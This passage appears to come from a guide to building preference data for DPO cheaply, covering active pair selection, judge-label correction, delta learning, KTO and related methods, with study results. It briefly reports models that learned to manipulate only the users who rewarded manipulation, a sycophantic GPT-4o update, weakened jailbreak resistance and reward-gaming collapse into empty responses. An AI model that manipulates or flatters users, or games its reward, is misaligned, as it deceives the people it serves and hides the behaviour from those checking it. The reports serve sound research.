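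The paper introduces two rules for choosing pairs of responses that may differ greatly in quality. *DeltaUCB* picks the pair with the largest difference between one response's upper bound and the other's lower bound. *Double reverse Thompson sampling* (DRTS) draws a random score for each response from between its bounds and picks the response with the highest score, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest.

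| Library notice | Estimated score | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| C | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| D | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

In this invented example, DeltaUCB compares B with D, because B may be as good as 2.5 and D as bad as −1.5. A and C have the largest estimated gap, but there is little left to learn about either. An older rule, InfoMax, selects the pair whose outcome is least certain, which here would be A and B, two good notices.

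Melikidze and colleagues used each rule to build a dataset from the same prompts. They ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through SFT, and separately trained a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The four tests cover maths, following precise instructions, truthfulness and open-ended answers (AlpacaEval 2.0).

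| How the pair was chosen | Responses judged per prompt | DPO, average of four tests | DPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 only | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +4.6 | +7.7 | +27.8 |
| Best of four against another of the four | 4 | +3.6 | +7.2 | +28.7 |
| Best against worst of all 30 | 30 | +11.1 | +28.9 | +31.8 |
| Large Qwen model against small one | 0 | +13.7 | +31.6 | +10.0 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +1.6 | +2.0 | +29.7 |
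| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +2.3 | +3.7 | +22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | +1.6 | +2.7 | +23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | +12.7 | +25.9 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +12.0 | +28.1 | +33.9 |

Three selection rules from earlier research, InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, all did worse than random selection for DPO. The last two are good at finding strong responses, but they often pair two strong responses, which leaves DPO little contrast to learn from.

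With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better average results than 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by the earlier rules. This supports the paper's claim that its methods can match ordinary selection with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. Reward models gained less and needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection. Much of the advantage in DPO comes from AlpacaEval 2.0. Without that benchmark, DRTS's lead over random choice shrinks from 8.1 points to 4.7.

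A judge model with 235 billion parameters supplied all the labels, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with human ones. The pairs from the two Qwen models gave the best DPO result even though nobody labelled them, and the larger model's response was always treated as the chosen one. This suggests that much of the benefit of DRTS and DeltaUCB comes from pairing a strong response with a clearly weaker one. The winner of such a pair is usually obvious, so a person who labels it mostly confirms what the group could have guessed. However, the Qwen pairs did much worse for reward models and for two alternatives to DPO.

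### A test in which random choice held up

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the model keeps writing new responses as it trains. The selection rule first keeps the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then picks the response pairs with the widest gap in the model's own DPO scores. The study compared this rule with random choice on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, using four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The labels came from three reward models (DeBERTa, Beaver and Skywork) and from versions of GPT-5.

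The paper gives results for 27 combinations of task, judge and model, most of them averaged over three training runs. Random choice had the higher win rate in 17 combinations and active selection in 10. The table shows seven of the 27. Win rates are against the SFT version, and "ability" is the change, in points, in the average score on seven standard tests of knowledge and common sense.

| Task | Model | Judge | Win rate, random (%) | Win rate, active (%) | Ability, random | Ability, active |
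|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3 1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness | Qwen3 1.7B | Skywork | 62.3 | 64.3 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Instructions | Llama 3.2 3B | DeBERTa | 80.7 | 43.9 | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B | Beaver | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B | DeBERTa | 78.9 | 97.4 | −12.4 | −0.4 |
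| Instructions | Gemma 2B | Skywork | 53.0 | 56.0 | −9.6 | −9.4 |

Active selection showed its clearest benefit on harmlessness with Gemma 2B. Under the Beaver and DeBERTa judges, Gemma lost much of its general ability in some runs with random pairs, but not in the runs with selected pairs. Active selection didn't reliably prevent such losses, though. On general instructions with the Skywork judge, Gemma lost over 9 points with either method, and in one combination with Llama, active selection caused the loss.

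Active selection took 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training, compared with 9 seconds for random choice. Oh and colleagues consider this hard to justify. Their objection is strong when a cheap judge model does the labelling, but weaker when people do. At $1.75 an hour, the price Raghavendra and colleagues paid for a graphics card, the extra three minutes cost about 8 cents. Even at several times that price, they cost less than one human comparison. For a group that pays people, the lack of a consistent benefit matters more than the extra time.

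### Does the pool of candidates explain the disagreement?

The most obvious difference between the two 2026 studies is where the responses came from. Suppose the scores of 30 responses to a prompt follow a bell curve. On average, the best and worst are then about 4.1 standard deviations apart, and two random responses about 1.1. If 30 models of varying quality wrote the responses and the standard deviation is 1 point, choosing the best and worst instead of a random pair widens the average gap from about 1.1 points to 4.1. If one model wrote them all and the standard deviation is 0.2 points, the gap only grows from about 0.2 points to 0.8.

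The best response is also about 2 points above average in the first case and 0.4 in the second. The quality of the chosen response largely limits what DPO can achieve, so selection helps less when every candidate comes from the model being trained. Oh and colleagues suggest instead that selection helps less because on-policy pairs are already so useful that random ones teach the model enough.

The pool can't be the whole explanation. Lin et al. and Jinnai and Honda also selected from the trained model's own responses, and both papers report gains. Three older rules did worse than random choice with the same 30 models to choose from.

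The selection rule probably matters too. A wide gap in the model's own DPO scores is a large DPO margin, and a pair that the model already orders correctly by a large margin has little effect on training. Lin and colleagues tested a rule that chooses pairs with wide gaps in these scores. It worked well on Gemma 2B but did worse than random choice on Llama 2. They think that wide gaps are often wrong early in training, when a label can correct them, and mostly right later. DRTS and DeltaUCB also look for wide gaps, but in quality estimates from a separate ensemble, and the model being trained has no margin on those pairs when DPO begins.

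A small group can take some easy precautions without knowing the best way to choose which pairs to label. It can drop nearly identical pairs, spread its labels over many prompts, and include responses from more than one model. A more elaborate rule should have to beat random choice on the group's own task, but 300 labels are too few to test whether it does.

### Correcting a judge model's labels

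A group can have a judge label every pair and ask people to correct the doubtful cases, instead of choosing pairs for people to label from scratch. The doubtful cases are hard to find without checking every pair. *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback; Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find them.

GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and a reward model trains on those labels. The reward model then scores both responses in each pair. If the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one, the label fits the general pattern in the data and is probably right. The label fits badly if the gap is near zero or negative.

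The team sorts the pairs by this gap. They reverse the labels at the very bottom, where the reward model strongly contradicts them, without human review. People label the pairs just above. The next training set combines the human labels, each repeated four times, with the model labels that fit well, and leaves out the doubtful ones in between. The team trains a new reward model on this set, and the cycle repeats.

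The team runs the whole process on a random quarter of the data to concentrate the human effort. Each round uses human labels for 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the full dataset. The final reward model then relabels all the pairs for DPO.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on two datasets that already had human labels, so they could reveal a label whenever the method required one. Human labels for 6% of Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations (about 9,700 of 161,000) raised accuracy on held-out pairs from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. For Reddit summaries, 7% of the human labels (about 6,500 of 93,000) raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on each set of labels, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the resulting models with the SFT version.

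| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, conversations (%) | Win rate, summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF, with the same number of human labels | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| All human | 55.7 | 60.2 |

With about 4,000 test prompts, the leads of about two points over all-human labels could be due to chance. The lead of nearly nine points over GPT-4o's labels on the conversations is much more convincing.

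The effect of human labels depends heavily on how they are added to the training set. In a test on conversations first labeled by GPT-4o mini, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. When the team neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful pairs, the same number of human labels raised it only to 75.8%. A few correct labels make little difference among many wrong ones, which may be one reason simple mixtures of human and model labels have not helped in other studies.

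The figure of 6 to 7% is probably too low for real annotators, who would contradict each other more than the simulated ones did. Before the experiments, the team trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed those that contradicted its predictions, 25% in the conversations and 20% in the summaries. These cleaned labels served both as the simulated annotators' answers and as the standard for accuracy. They were easier for another reward model to predict because a reward model had already made them consistent. The row for all-human labels also uses the cleaned labels. With the original labels, the win rate on the conversations was 51.0%.

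The method can also miss errors that come from a consistent bias in the judge, because it looks for labels that don't fit the pattern and these errors form a pattern themselves. If GPT-4o always preferred long library notices, the reward model would learn the same preference and rank the wrong labels among the most trusted. To guard against serious misalignment, Xu and colleagues have people check a few of the trusted pairs, fewer than one in a thousand of all pairs. A small group should check more, because this is the only step that can expose a consistent bias.

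Labelling six per cent of a large dataset is also a lot of work. At $0.67 to $1.30 each, 9,700 labels cost about $6,500 to $12,600. The method saves money for a company that would otherwise label everything, but a group with a budget of 500 labels would have to start from a much smaller set of pairs, and the study didn't test whether the method works on a set that small.

### Routing pairs and spreading labels

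A group can also decide before any training which pairs go to people and which go to a model judge. This is called *routing*. The simplest signal that a pair should go to people is disagreement, such as when two judges from different model families pick different winners, or when swapping the order of the responses changes one judge's verdict.

Suppose a judge labels 80% of all pairs correctly but contradicts itself on 20% of them, and gets only half of those doubtful pairs right. It must then be right on 87.5% of the rest. If people who are right 84% of the time label the doubtful pairs instead, overall accuracy rises from 80% to about 87%. If they label a random 20% of all pairs, it rises only to about 81%. The doubtful pairs are probably harder for people too. If people get only 65% of them right, having people label them raises overall accuracy to 83%.

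A method called Hybrid Preferences trains a model to predict how good a reward model would result from each way of dividing the pairs between people and a model judge. It then chooses the division with the best predicted result. Training the predictor requires a set of pairs with both human and model labels, which is an extra cost for a new language or field.

A few human labels can also be used to label many more pairs automatically. After DPO on a small seed set, the model can score any response itself. It can then generate two new responses to a prompt, label the higher-scoring one as chosen, and train on the pair. Spread Preference Annotation works this way, with extra steps to reduce the effect of wrong labels. It needs no outside judge, so it is attractive where judge models are weak.

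The risk is that the model trains on its own mistakes. The new labels contain no information about people's preferences beyond what was in the seed set. RLTHF gives some indirect evidence of this limit, because when Xu and colleagues ran five rounds without any human labels, accuracy on the conversations went from 75.0% to 75.7%. A seed set of a few dozen pairs would be a particularly poor start, because a model easily overfits so few pairs.

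### How many comparisons does a test need?

No cheap substitute exists for asking people whether they prefer the finished model. When a win rate is near 50%, the 95% margin of error on $n$ independent comparisons is about

$$\pm\, 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

| Comparisons | Margin of error (points) | Cost at $1.30 each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 | $130 |
| 200 | ±6.9 | $260 |
| 500 | ±4.4 | $650 |
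| 2,048 | ±2.2 | $2,660 |

A win rate of 56% on 100 comparisons could therefore mean anything from a clear loss to a large improvement. A hundred comparisons are enough to catch a model that has become much worse, but not to choose between two similar versions. Comparing similar versions directly is better than comparing each with the same reference answers, because the difference between two separately measured win rates has a margin of error about 1.4 times that of a single win rate.

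The comparisons should use a random sample of the prompts that users are likely to send, excluding any that appeared in training. Pairs left over from active selection are unsuitable because they were chosen for being unusual. If the same prompt appears several times, or one annotator supplies most of the judgments, the true margin of error is wider than the one the formula gives.

The margin also accounts only for the choice of test prompts and leaves out variation between training runs. In one setting with random pairs, Oh and colleagues measured an average win rate of 73.7% for Llama 3.2 3B over three runs, with a standard deviation of 38.7 points. When results vary that much between runs, training a second time is more informative than using a larger test set.

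### Combining human and model verdicts

*Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method that uses many model verdicts to get more out of a few human ones. A judge compares the old and new models on a large number of prompts, $N$, and people do the same on a random sample of $n$ prompts that the judge also evaluates. The estimated win rate is

$$\hat{w} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - f_j)$$

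where $f$ is 1 if the judge prefers the new model and 0 otherwise, and $h$ is the same for the human verdict. The first term is the judge's win rate, and the second is the average amount by which people differ from the judge.

Suppose the judge gives the library's new model a win rate of 60% on 5,000 prompts. On 200 other prompts, the judge prefers the new model 61% of the time and people prefer it 55% of the time. The correction is −6 points, so the estimate is 54%. If the judge and the people disagreed on 10% of the 200 prompts, the estimate's margin of error is about 4.5 points. The human verdicts alone would have given 55% with a margin of 6.9 points. The judge alone would have given 60%, which is probably wrong despite its margin of only 1.4 points.

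The method stays accurate on average even when the judge is biased, because the human sample measures the bias. How much it helps depends on how often the judge and people agree on individual comparisons. With win rates near 50% and practically unlimited model verdicts, the variance of the correction is about the disagreement rate divided by $n$, while an estimate from the human verdicts alone has a variance of $0.25/n$. The simple version therefore helps only if agreement exceeds 75%. A refined version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less reliable, so a poor judge does little harm.

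| Agreement between judge and people | 100 human labels are worth, simple version | 100 human labels are worth, weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 76 | 113 |
| 75% | 100 | 133 |
| 85% | 167 | 196 |
| 90% | 250 | 278 |

In the checks by Rafailov and colleagues and by Banerjee and colleagues, people and judge models agreed on 66 to 78% of comparisons. At those rates, even the weighted version of the method makes 100 human labels worth fewer than 150. That is a gain for a few dollars of model labels, but far less than a tenfold one. In a small language or an expert field, agreement may be lower, and the method would then save even fewer labels.

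### When the win rate rises and ability falls

A precise win rate can also miss a serious failure, especially if the same judge labels the training data and tests the model. Oh and colleagues tracked Gemma 2B's responses to 16 prompts while it trained for harmlessness with the Beaver reward model.

| Training step | Average length (characters) | Empty responses | Win rate according to the judge |
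|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 0 of 16 | 50% |
| 100 | 97 | 1 of 16 | Not reported |
| 200 | 59 | 10 of 16 | Not reported |
| 300 | 4 | 15 of 16 | Not reported |
| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 | Over 70% |

The model had learned to write nothing, which may have scored well because an empty response can't contain anything harmful. In another collapsed run, Llama 3.2 3B was asked what naphthalene does and replied with a remark about an election. Smaller losses are harder to spot. With random pairs and the DeBERTa judge, Qwen3 1.7B reached a win rate of 98% on harmlessness while its average on the ability tests fell by more than 5 points.

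Anyone who read the empty responses would have noticed the problem at once, so it is worth having people read even 20 responses at each stage of training. A group should also run a set of standard ability tests before and after DPO. These have known answers, so running them takes only computing time. The tests should cover the language and subject the model will work in, because a model can keep its English scores and still get worse at Swahili. If ability drops, the group can go back to an earlier version or train again with a higher $\beta$.

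## What can be done without paying for comparisons?

A group that uses its human labels for testing still needs training data. Besides having a judge model label pairs, it can download published pairs, build pairs in which the better response is known in advance, or use ratings from a product's users. It can also pair a few examples of good work with the model's own attempts, or have the model judge its own responses.

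### Published datasets

The simplest option is to run DPO on preference pairs that someone else has already paid for. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares five public datasets by training the same models on each with the same settings. TuluDPO and ORPO (named after a training method) are general mixtures, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 focus on helpfulness, and Code-Preference-Pairs contains only programming tasks.

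Llama 3.3 70B graded each prompt for clarity and difficulty and sorted it by type of task. A separate reward model then scored both responses in every pair. In four of the datasets, it gave the rejected response the higher score in 20 to 30% of pairs. HelpSteer2 also had many pairs with nearly equal scores, and 35% of its prompts were rated average or worse, often because they left out context.

The table gives average scores on 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths, instruction following and code. "Filtered" means the team dropped the pairs that the reward model ranked in the opposite order.

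| Dataset | Size | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama, filtered | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | | 50.1 | | 56.6 | |
| TuluDPO | 273,000 pairs | 54.0 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| ORPO | 44,000 pairs | 52.1 | 53.0 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 prompts | 51.4 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,700 prompts | 50.4 | 51.4 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 pairs | 50.2 | 50.6 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
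| UltraMix, the team's own mixture | 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | | 62.1 | |

A disputed label may still be correct. If the original labels and the reward model were each wrong on 15% of pairs, independently, they would disagree about 25% of the time. Dropping the disputed pairs would cut the share of wrong labels from 15% to about 3%. By the earlier formula for label noise, the remaining three quarters of the data would carry about a third more information than the full set. The gain would be smaller if the labels and the reward model shared biases, and here they might, because the reward model's training data included UltraFeedback.

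UltraMix began with the pairs from all five datasets that had clear prompts, an undisputed order and a high-scoring chosen response. Removing duplicates, which arose because TuluDPO already contains much of UltraFeedback, left 170,000 pairs. Models trained on these did only slightly better overall than models trained on TuluDPO, and did worse on code and instruction following. The final mixture adds 17,000 maths and code pairs, and 3,000 question and reasoning pairs whose prompts had been rated only average. It is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and scored about two points higher.

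No single filter was enough. Llama scored 51.7 when trained on the five pooled datasets with only the disputed pairs removed, below the 54.0 it got from TuluDPO alone. The balance of tasks seems to matter as much as the correctness of the labels. Filtering HelpSteer3 to keep only pairs with a large difference in score also hurt performance, but this discarded 60% of the pairs, so the smaller dataset may be part of the reason.

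The two-point lead is probably slightly overstated, because Djuhera and colleagues adjusted the recipe after seeing the results on the same tests. Six other models also did better with UltraMix than with TuluDPO, by 1.1 to 1.9 points, so the advantage doesn't depend on one model. But the tests mostly measure skills with a correct answer, so they can't show whether people would like the responses better. Filtering with a reward model also removes legitimate minority tastes along with mistakes.

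A group building a general English assistant can start from UltraMix without repeating this work, since the team has released both the mixture and its annotations. If nobody has published comparisons close to a group's language or field, filtering won't help, because it can't add comparisons of Swahili answers or court filings to datasets that lack them.

### Pairs with a known winner

For some tasks, a computer can decide which response is better. In maths, as Lambert describes, the chosen response can be one that reaches the correct answer and the rejected response one that doesn't. To make these pairs, the developer has the model attempt each question several times and checks the attempts against an answer key. Code can be checked in the same way if the developer has tests for it.

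The questions have to be of suitable difficulty. If the model gets a question right with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ attempts include at least one right and one wrong answer is

$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

With four attempts, a question the model gets right half the time produces a usable pair 88% of the time. If the model is right 5% or 95% of the time, the figure drops to 19%. A group with a weak model may therefore get few pairs from the questions it most wants the model to learn.

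Developers can also build preference pairs from instructions with a checkable rule. Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer asks a model for the poem with and without the rule, then labels the first response as chosen and the second as rejected. The prompt in the finished pair has to include the rule, or the model could not learn when to follow it.

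A library could do this with a 15-word limit for notices. A short script should confirm that the chosen notice keeps to the limit and the rejected one breaks it, because a model sometimes ignores a rule it was given or happens to follow one it wasn't. The two notices will usually differ in other ways. Lambert thinks the poem written without the rule was also the worse poem, so a model trained on such a pair could learn something unrelated to the rule.

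Code-Preference-Pairs takes this idea further by damaging good responses on purpose. Each pair contains a working program with an explanation and a copy with bugs added and the explanation removed. In the experiments by Djuhera and colleagues, training on this dataset raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from 57.9 to 70.7%, a larger gain than with any of the other four datasets. But Llama's score on a set of school science questions fell from 55.0 to 45.1%, and the model lost about seven points on each of two tests of common sense. Qwen gained about as much in programming and lost much less elsewhere.

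The dataset also includes explanations only with the chosen programs, so a model can tell them from the rejected ones without noticing the bug. In some pairs, both versions of the code do the same thing and only the comments differ. Anyone who makes pairs by damaging good responses should change nothing else about them, and should mix the pairs with general ones so that the model doesn't lose other abilities.

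### A stronger model against a weaker one

Most requests have no answer key, but a developer can still guess which of two models will usually answer better. The developer collects prompts, has a larger and a smaller model respond to each one, and labels the larger model's response as chosen. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) call this *delta learning* in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, and argue that such pairs can improve even a model that already writes better responses than either of the other two.

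The first test used a feature that is easy to count, bold headings. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters used an average of 5.9 per response. After SFT on responses with three headings, it used 4.4, as one would expect from imitation. After DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two, it used 81. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The model had learned the direction of the difference between the responses, and in the 81-heading case it went far beyond anything in the data, turning nearly every word into a heading.

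The formula by Pan and colleagues helps to explain this, because what counts in it is how much more common a feature is among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Suppose a larger model gives the closing time in the first sentence of 30% of its library notices, and a smaller one does so in 20%. The model in training already does it half the time. Copying the larger model would pull it down towards 30%. DPO multiplies its odds of putting the time first by

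$$\left(\frac{0.3/0.7}{0.2/0.8}\right)^{1/\beta} \approx 1.71^{1/\beta}$$

if it fits the data perfectly. With $\beta = 1$, the model would put the time first in 63% of its notices, and at the usual $\beta$ of 0.1 it would do so almost always. Real training normally stops well before a perfect fit, but it moves in the same direction.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for a simple classifier that sorts inputs into two groups. They represent each of the two teachers as a vector of length 1, made up of a part that points towards the correct answer, $\theta^\star$, and an error $e$. On average, training moves the student in the direction of the difference between the chosen teacher, $\theta_c$, and the rejected one, $\theta_r$:

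$$\theta_c - \theta_r = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)\,\theta^\star + (e_c - e_r)$$

where $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely each teacher agrees with the correct answer. As long as the chosen teacher is the better one, the first term points the right way, however poor both teachers are. Any error that they share cancels. What remains of the errors does little harm when there are many dimensions, because it is then unlikely to line up with the student's own errors, though it can still do damage if training goes on too long. For example, a student that is 80% accurate can learn from teachers that are 70 and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs of that strength would help it.

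The main experiment used about 265,000 prompts from the data for Tülu 3, an open model. Tülu 3's developers had spent roughly $10,000 to have GPT-4o label their response pairs. Geng and colleagues replaced the responses and the labels. The table shows the average score on 11 standard tests and how often the trained model resisted *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

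| Preference pairs | Chosen model's own score | Trained model's score | Jailbreaks resisted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu 3 8B, SFT version) | | 57.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 74.7 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | | 63.0 | 79.1 |

Training on the best set of cheap pairs worked as well as training on the original data. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of these pairs, and training on its labels gave about the same average, 62.9, so knowing which model was bigger was as useful here as paying for a judge.

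Widening the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses helped until the gap reached about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale, after which it made little difference. Pan and colleagues also found that making the rejected response worse soon stopped helping. The two papers' results differ more on the chosen response. In the Tülu experiments, its quality hardly mattered once it reached the student's level, while Pan and colleagues saw large gains from better chosen responses. The results may differ because Pan and colleagues measured open-ended answers on a single benchmark, whereas the Tülu average consists mostly of tests with correct answers.

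Two datasets made the student model worse. Both took the chosen responses from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions. Even the rejected responses were much better than the student's own, and during training the student became less likely to produce either kind. Geng and colleagues suspect that it was losing useful behavior it had already learned. A clearly weak model is therefore a safer source of rejected responses than one only slightly weaker than the model that wrote the chosen responses.

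Another risk, shown in the last column of the table, is that DPO also amplifies any bad habit the bigger model has more often than the smaller one. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5-billion one, and the student trained on their pairs lost 15 points of resistance. This can't be the whole explanation, because the larger Llama model resists jailbreaks better than the smaller one, and the student trained on the Llama pairs still lost eight points. Geng and colleagues think the Tülu prompts may be partly responsible.

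*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar side effect, in which a model picks up a tendency to agree with the user from pairs on neutral subjects. Its experiments include pairs from large and small Qwen models. Reading the training data might not reveal such a problem, so a group that uses delta learning should test the finished model for flattery and safety as well as skill.

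Developers have already used the method for released models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B made the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 reasoning model worse, but that pairing those same responses with much worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B produced a useful signal for DPO. Hugging Face made pairs with the same two models for the reasoning mode of SmolLM3 and trained on them with a variant of DPO. In both cases the chosen responses came from a strong model, so these releases are better evidence that the contrast helps than that two weak models are enough.

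The recipe doesn't always work on a new model without changes. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using the Olmo 3 pairs to run DPO on a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks. Training appeared to go well, but the model scored lower than it had after SFT. The team fixed this by switching off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among the sub-networks.

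Relying on one pair of models can also limit the gain. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on several sets of response pairs. Sets built from one larger and one smaller model raised its average on seven tests by 0.2 to 1.3 points, compared with 3.2 points for the mixed OLMo 2 dataset. About two fifths of the 3.2-point gain came from an instruction-following test. Using several pairs of models is an inexpensive precaution because it makes the quirks of any one model less consistent across the data.

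A group working in a small language can't predict its results from these experiments. Geng and colleagues didn't test other languages or specialist subjects. If neither model can write the language, the larger one may not be reliably better, so someone who speaks it should compare about 50 pairs before any training.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

A product with users can collect ratings at almost no cost by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each response. DPO can't use these ratings directly, because each one judges a single response rather than comparing two. In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced *Kahneman-Tversky optimization* (KTO), which can. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point.

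KTO uses the same log-ratio as DPO, $\ell_\theta(y)$, which measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. It compares this number with a reference point $z$, an estimate of how far the model has moved on average. In outline, the loss for one rated response is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_{+}\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\ell_\theta(y) - z)\big)\big] & \text{after a thumbs-up} \\ \lambda_{-}\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z - \ell_\theta(y))\big)\big] & \text{after a thumbs-down} \end{cases}$$

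Training pushes responses with a thumbs-up above the reference point and those with a thumbs-down below it. The weights $\lambda_{+}$ and $\lambda_{-}$ correct for an imbalance between the two. For example, if users leave 900 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, the developer can give each thumbs-down nine times the weight.

KTO also treats surprising labels differently from DPO. In DPO, a pair has more influence the more strongly the model's ranking contradicts it. In KTO, a rating has the most influence when the response is near the reference point, and less the further the response is from that point in either direction. At a scaled distance of 3 on the wrong side, the influence is less than a fifth of its maximum. This protects the model from accidental clicks, but the model can also learn too little from correct ratings that are hard to fit.

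Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In the budget experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues, KTO's results improved with more data much as DPO's did, and SFT again worked better below 1,000 examples. Single ratings therefore save the cost of finding comparisons but don't obviously reduce the amount of data needed.

The greater difficulty is that users aren't trying to label data. Many never click, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. A reader who asks the library's assistant to renew an overdue book may give a thumbs-down to a polite and accurate refusal, so the rating reflects disappointment at the news as well as the quality of the response. In a comparison, that disappointment affects both responses equally because they answer the same request.

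Users also tend to reward agreement. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with asking whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, since people may favour answers that flatter their own views. User ratings always have this weakness. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The company later said that the update had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signals that had limited flattery.

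A model can even learn to treat users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO to train models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative answers. When only 2% of users rewarded manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving normally with everyone else. An average rating, or a small sample of ordinary conversations, could easily miss the manipulation.

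Small groups have a more basic problem, because they get few ratings. If an assistant has 200 conversations a day and users rate 2% of them, collecting 1,000 ratings will take more than eight months. The group also needs permission to train on the conversations. With so few ratings, reading the thumbs-down cases and writing better answers to them may be more useful than running KTO.

### A handful of demonstrations

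A group with ten good examples can use them for SFT. It can also turn each one into preference pairs by treating it as better than whatever the model writes. *Show, Don't Tell* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this idea called DITTO, short for Demonstration Iterated Task Optimization.

DITTO starts with SFT on the demonstrations. The model then writes several responses to the same prompts, and DPO trains it to prefer the person's demonstration to each of them. As the model improves, its new responses go into new pairs. DITTO also assumes that later versions of the model are better than earlier ones, so it adds pairs in which a later version's response beats an earlier version's, and others in which the demonstration beats an old response.

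With fewer than ten demonstrations per person or task, DITTO trained models to imitate the style of individual writers of emails, news articles and blog posts. Sixteen people also tested it with their own examples. Across these tests, its win rate averaged 19 points higher than those of the alternatives, which included SFT and putting the examples in the prompt. This is a strong result for so little data, but it concerns the style of one writer or one kind of text and doesn't show that ten examples can produce a good general assistant.

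In their sonnet experiment, Feng and Yang used a simpler form of the same idea and found no clear gain, but their model was tiny and they did not generate new responses during training. The contrast suggests that fresh responses and a capable starting model matter, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

One weakness of this method is that it always labels the demonstration as better, even when the model has written something just as good. Once the model writes that well, training mostly reinforces accidental differences, such as a writer's favourite opening. With only ten demonstrations, the model can also start to repeat them. It helps to hold back two or three demonstrations and stop training when the model's attempts at those prompts no longer improve.

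Many organisations already have suitable examples in their files. A library, for instance, can add a one-line request to each notice its staff wrote in the past. Staff who correct a model's drafts also produce pairs as they work, with the corrected version as the chosen response and the draft as the rejected one. Geng and colleagues suggest using light edits of weak responses as data for delta learning, though they haven't tested this. An advantage of such pairs is that the two versions differ mainly where a person saw something to fix.

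### A model that labels its own responses

*Self-rewarding training* needs the least outside data, because the model being trained is also the judge. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024) introduced the method. The model writes four responses to a prompt and scores each out of five against written criteria. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a preference pair. After DPO on these pairs, the new model repeats the process, and any improvement in its judging carries into the next round.

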